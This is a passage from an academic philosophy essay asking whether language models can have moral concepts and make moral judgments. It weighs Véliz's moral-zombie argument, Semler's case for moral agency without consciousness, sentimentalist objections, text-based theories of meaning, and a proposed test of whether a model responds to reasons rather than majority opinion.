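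Saim and Jiang also claim that people don't show the models' pattern, but their evidence is limited. Four people rated 100 of the situations, and their average rating rose slightly whether the added emotion was positive or negative. One of the four followed the models' pattern. Saim and Jiang also mention a 2025 study by Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen of dilemmas from the same forum. It found almost the opposite problem, with models overlooking emotional cues that people relied on.

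### Whether a judge must have felt pain

The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that nothing without feelings can be a moral agent. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically just like a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without being sad. A *moral* zombie would also give to charity, betray its friends and apologize to them, all without feeling anything. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies, because they make decisions that affect people but feel nothing. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

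1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does.
2. This requires understanding what it is to hurt or benefit someone.
3. Nobody can understand that without having felt pain and pleasure.
4. Moral zombies and algorithms have felt neither.
5. So they are not moral agents.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks an AI's "values" would be at most "items on a list", perhaps each with a number showing its importance.

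But a man born unable to feel physical pain could step off the woman's foot when she complains, surely because it hurts her. Véliz could answer that the man has been lonely or disappointed, so he knows what it is to feel bad. She doesn't require people to have felt every kind of pain, and accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labour.

Jen Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, asks why a little experience should make so much difference to moral understanding. Moral judges always have to understand things beyond their own experience. We can't imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, but we understand why it may be wrong to hurt one. Someone who has only felt ordinary sadness shouldn't assume she knows from it what depression is like.

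Véliz could reasonably reply that even if our own pain doesn't tell us what an octopus feels, it may tell us what it is for *anything* to feel bad. Someone who had never felt bad might know only that octopuses pull away from electric shocks, and might not see why this matters more than a thermostat switching off. This makes it plausible that a language model's understanding of suffering is badly incomplete. But a person can have a concept without fully understanding it, and Véliz's conclusion is about moral agency, which requires more than having the concept WRONG. A judge with a poor grasp of suffering might still think it wrong to break a promise or let someone else take the blame.

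Véliz also claims that nobody can persuade an algorithm with reasons, only program it differently. That fits her example of software that finds poor people online so that low-quality colleges can advertise to them. It fits language models less well, because a model's verdict often changes when someone mentions a new consideration, as it did in Sauter and Schirmer's study. She could object that the consideration is just another input to the model, since Sauter and Schirmer could also make models more or less sensitive to such considerations by adjusting their internal activity directly. But alcohol can change a person's verdicts too, and we don't conclude from this that reasons never change them.

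She also worries, more practically, that blaming algorithms will let the people who design and use them avoid responsibility. This is a good reason not to punish a chatbot, but it isn't evidence about whether a chatbot can think that something is wrong.

### The pigeon-watcher

Véliz calls her view Humean because she thinks beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally. *The heart of an AI* develops the Humean case further, arguing that people's moral sense depends on sympathy, which they refine through relationships with others. An AI has no sympathy, so it cannot develop a moral sense or make proper moral judgments, even if it can often tell which action people would consider best.

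The paper compares such an AI to a researcher who has watched pigeons for years. Pigeons can navigate by sensing the Earth's magnetic field. The researcher becomes very good at predicting where they will fly, but he can't find a route by sensing the field himself.

This is a good illustration of the difference between predicting a judgment and making one, but as an argument about concepts it supports the opposite conclusion. The researcher can't sense the magnetic field, but he has the concept MAGNETIC FIELD and understands it far better than any pigeon. With a compass, he could use the field to find his way. A sentimentalist can reply, as with the blind woman's device, that there is no compass for wrongness. The lack of one would explain why a model makes mistakes, but not why it couldn't have the concept of wrongness.

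*The heart of an AI* also predicts that a machine without a moral sense would apply general standards and neglect the details of particular situations. This now looks doubtful, since small changes in the details altered nearly every model's choices in Sauter and Schirmer's study, though this alone does not show that the choices changed in the right way.

Hume's copy principle would exclude language models more directly, since a model has never felt disapproval. By the same argument, a model trained only on text has no idea of red or of the taste of salt, because it has no impressions of any kind. Anyone who thinks such a model can still have the concept SALT needs another reason to deny that it can have WRONG. Denying it both concepts is a claim about whether language models can think at all, and has little to do with sympathy.

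Hume's argument from motivation is harder to answer, because a model could output moral verdicts that didn't influence anything else it did. Models do refuse some requests, such as those for hate speech, which looks a little like Tomas's policy of not stealing. Véliz suggests that a chess program with a moral objection to chess could at least switch itself off in protest. She would presumably say that a chatbot's refusals don't count, because its developers trained it to refuse. Ruth's parents also trained her not to steal, but she can ask whether they were right, and a refusal alone doesn't show that a model can question its training in this way.

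### A robot without consciousness

Semler imagines helping to build a robot that is a moral agent but isn't conscious. By consciousness, Semler means experience, such as the way pain hurts. The robot needs moral concepts, and Semler argues that it could have them:

1. To have a concept is, roughly, to be able to use it accurately and appropriately.
2. Some concepts, such as ATOM and EQUALITY, clearly don't require any particular experience.
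3. Others have a connection with experience but don't depend on it. People can know what sandpaper is without having touched any, and what a promise is without anyone having broken one to them.
4. Only experience can teach someone what pain feels like. But to think about *other people's* pain, we use a concept that doesn't depend on feeling it ourselves.
5. Nobody grasps every aspect of any concept. Someone who doesn't know what pain feels like can still know that people want it to stop and that causing it is bad, which is enough to know what she ought to do about it.
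6. There is no good reason to think that moral concepts depend on experience in some special way.
7. So a being without consciousness can have moral concepts.

Semler does not think just any use of a word is enough for having the concept. A thinker may also need to recombine her concepts, so that if she can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary, she can also think that cats are cute. To have moral concepts, she should at least be able to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones.

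Semler then considers an objection from Raffaele Rodogno, who took a neo-sentimentalist view in 2016. Rodogno argued that people can use "morally wrong" correctly only if they have mastered when to attribute certain emotions, and that this requires having felt them. He compared someone without moral emotions to a blind woman with a colour-detecting device, much like Michael Smith's. She can learn most of what follows from something being red or blue, but Rodogno thought she couldn't grasp the connection between blue and calmness, because that connection depends on how blue looks.

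Semler makes three replies. First, missing a few inferences doesn't deprive the woman of the concept RED. Second, she can learn that blue calms people, find out why, and even work out that red might suggest anger because people associate it with fire and blood. Third, a zombie would use moral concepts exactly as we do, so one can use them correctly without feeling anything.

The first two replies are convincing, and Tomas could make them too. The second is close to the argument from parts, according to which he can judge that guilt and anger are fitting without having felt either. The third reply doesn't help Tomas, because a zombie resembles Ruth much more than he does. When someone cheats a zombie, its heart races, it shouts and it tries to get even. It has everything that goes with anger except the experience. If emotions are goals and urges, as D'Arms and Jacobson think, a zombie may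 well get angry. A sentimentalist could then say that the zombie has the concept WRONG, while Tomas and the language model do not, because nothing in them does what anger does. Semler's argument is about consciousness, so someone could accept it and still think moral concepts require affect.

A sentimentalist can also reject the first step of Semler's argument, that having a concept is a matter of using it well. On this definition, feelings matter only if they improve the concept's use. Sentimentalists who think that a moral judgment *is* a feeling will not accept the definition, so Semler would have to defend it separately to persuade them.

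Semler doesn't claim that any existing AI has moral concepts, and admits that the argument is partly speculative. In a later paper, *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), Semler argues that even if nonconscious moral agents existed, their lack of feeling would help to explain why people should make certain decisions themselves. Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, goes further, concluding from the performance of language models that machines can already engage in moral cognition. But Freire and colleagues warn against inferring a capacity directly from performance. If a good predictor could perform the same way as a judge, the performance is weak evidence that a model is a judge.

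### Learning morality from text

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, offer a theory of how a model could get moral concepts from text. On their view, meaning is a relation in which one experience, the sign, picks out another, the object, as a name picks out a person. A concept is a network of these relations, which people learn from the society around them. A child hears that fairness means rewarding effort, then that it means treating people impartially, and gradually connects the word with many other things. When she shouts "That's unfair!" she draws on all of these connections.

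Pock and colleagues think we can treat a whole society as having concepts too. They call this shared system of meaning the "social totality". It includes fairness and the many conflicting things people have meant by "fair" over the centuries. Most of those meanings survive in writing, so all text taken together is a good model of the shared system. A language model learns the statistical patterns in that text, and the researchers conclude that it grasps morality "in concept" even before its developers train it to behave well. They think lacking a body may even help the model, because bodily experience is particular to each person rather than shared. They concede that models miss moral ideas that cultures have passed on mainly in speech.

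The theory fits rather badly with the assumption that models feel nothing. It defines signs and objects as experiences, but a model's signs and objects are pieces of text. If the model experiences nothing, it has no signs in the theory's sense. Pock and colleagues anticipate the objection that people merely read meaning into a model's output, and reply that we also read meaning into what other people say. But Ruth knows that she means something by "wrong", and other people are similar enough to her that it is reasonable to think they do too. She has less reason to think this of a language model, which is much less like her.

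Grasping everything people have meant by "fair" is also different from thinking that something is fair. The writings a model learns from include those of slave owners and abolitionists, and a record of both views is not a judgment in favor of either. Pock and colleagues accept something like this when they say that models lack the focus that leads a person to settle on one meaning. If a model called it acceptable to help a friend spread fake news, they would not immediately treat this as an error, because it might reflect a moral outlook that some people have.

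Judging that something is wrong requires taking a side, which a model cannot do if it holds everyone's opinions at once. After pretraining, developers train the model further towards a consistent set of answers. Pock and colleagues object to much of this training because it replaces the variety of human values with those of a few people, but it may bring the model closer to making moral judgments.

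### What deference gives a model

A language model seems a good candidate for deferential possession of moral concepts. Like Burge's arthritis patient, it uses a word much as other people do, in its case the writers of its training texts. Its training also consists largely of corrections. So if a model thinks anything when it outputs "That was wrong", it may well be thinking that the act was wrong, even if it understands wrongness poorly.

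But deference can't show that the model thinks anything. Deference helps to settle what a thought is about, and the patient already had many thoughts about his wrists and his father. A parrot that picked up the word "arthritis" at a doctor's surgery would not believe that anyone had it. This doubt about whether the model thinks gives sentimentalists no special support, because it also arises when a model outputs a sentence about quarks.

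A thinker who defers to others also has to be selective about whose corrections he accepts. A patient who believes his doctor in the morning and a faith healer in the afternoon isn't deferring to doctors. Suppose a model agrees with one person that it was wrong to let a cleaner take the blame, then agrees with another, who gives no new reason, that it was fine. It would be hard to say whose understanding of "wrong" the model relies on.

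Pock and colleagues note that the data used to train new models increasingly includes text written by other models. If this went far enough, a model would learn mostly from text that other models had written. Its use of "wrong" would still derive from people with feelings, but only in the way that the survivors' use would if everyone capable of anger or guilt had died out.

### Disagreeing with everyone

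Models can predict what people will call wrong, though far from perfectly, and the evidence for this is clearer than for the other two things an outsider might do with a moral word. Saim and Jiang cite a 2026 study by Giuseppe Russo and colleagues in which models matched human judgments much less well when people disagreed among themselves. We'd expect this if models mostly follow the majority, but it doesn't prove that they do, because someone making her own judgments would also match other people less often on divisive questions.

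There is some evidence that models can extend moral words to new cases. The best models usually rated the reasonable claims about dinner above the unreasonable ones, though the claims came from a dataset published in 2020, so the models might have seen some of them in training. Models are less likely to have seen Sauter and Schirmer's altered dilemmas, and they still responded to morally relevant details. But a model that was only predicting what people would say about these cases could have given the same answers.

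Neither study tested whether a model can argue that a whole community is mistaken. As with psychopaths, a researcher could ask a model about a cruelty that a whole society accepts, but a model that condemned the society might only be repeating what people have written. Reformers have written a great deal about slavery and child labour, for example, and people have often written that everyone might be mistaken.

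A better test would use a custom that nobody has written about. Suppose that in an invented town, families hide all letters addressed to anyone who has lost an election, and everyone thinks this is fine, including the losers. A model might object that the losers will believe their friends have forgotten them. The researcher could first tell it that people in every other society approve of the custom too, and then that the losers had asked their families to keep the letters until they felt ready to read them. If the model kept its objection after the first message and withdrew it after the second, it would be responding to the reasons rather than to the number of people who disagreed. Tomas would respond the same way to both messages, and Ruth would probably take his objection as a moral one.
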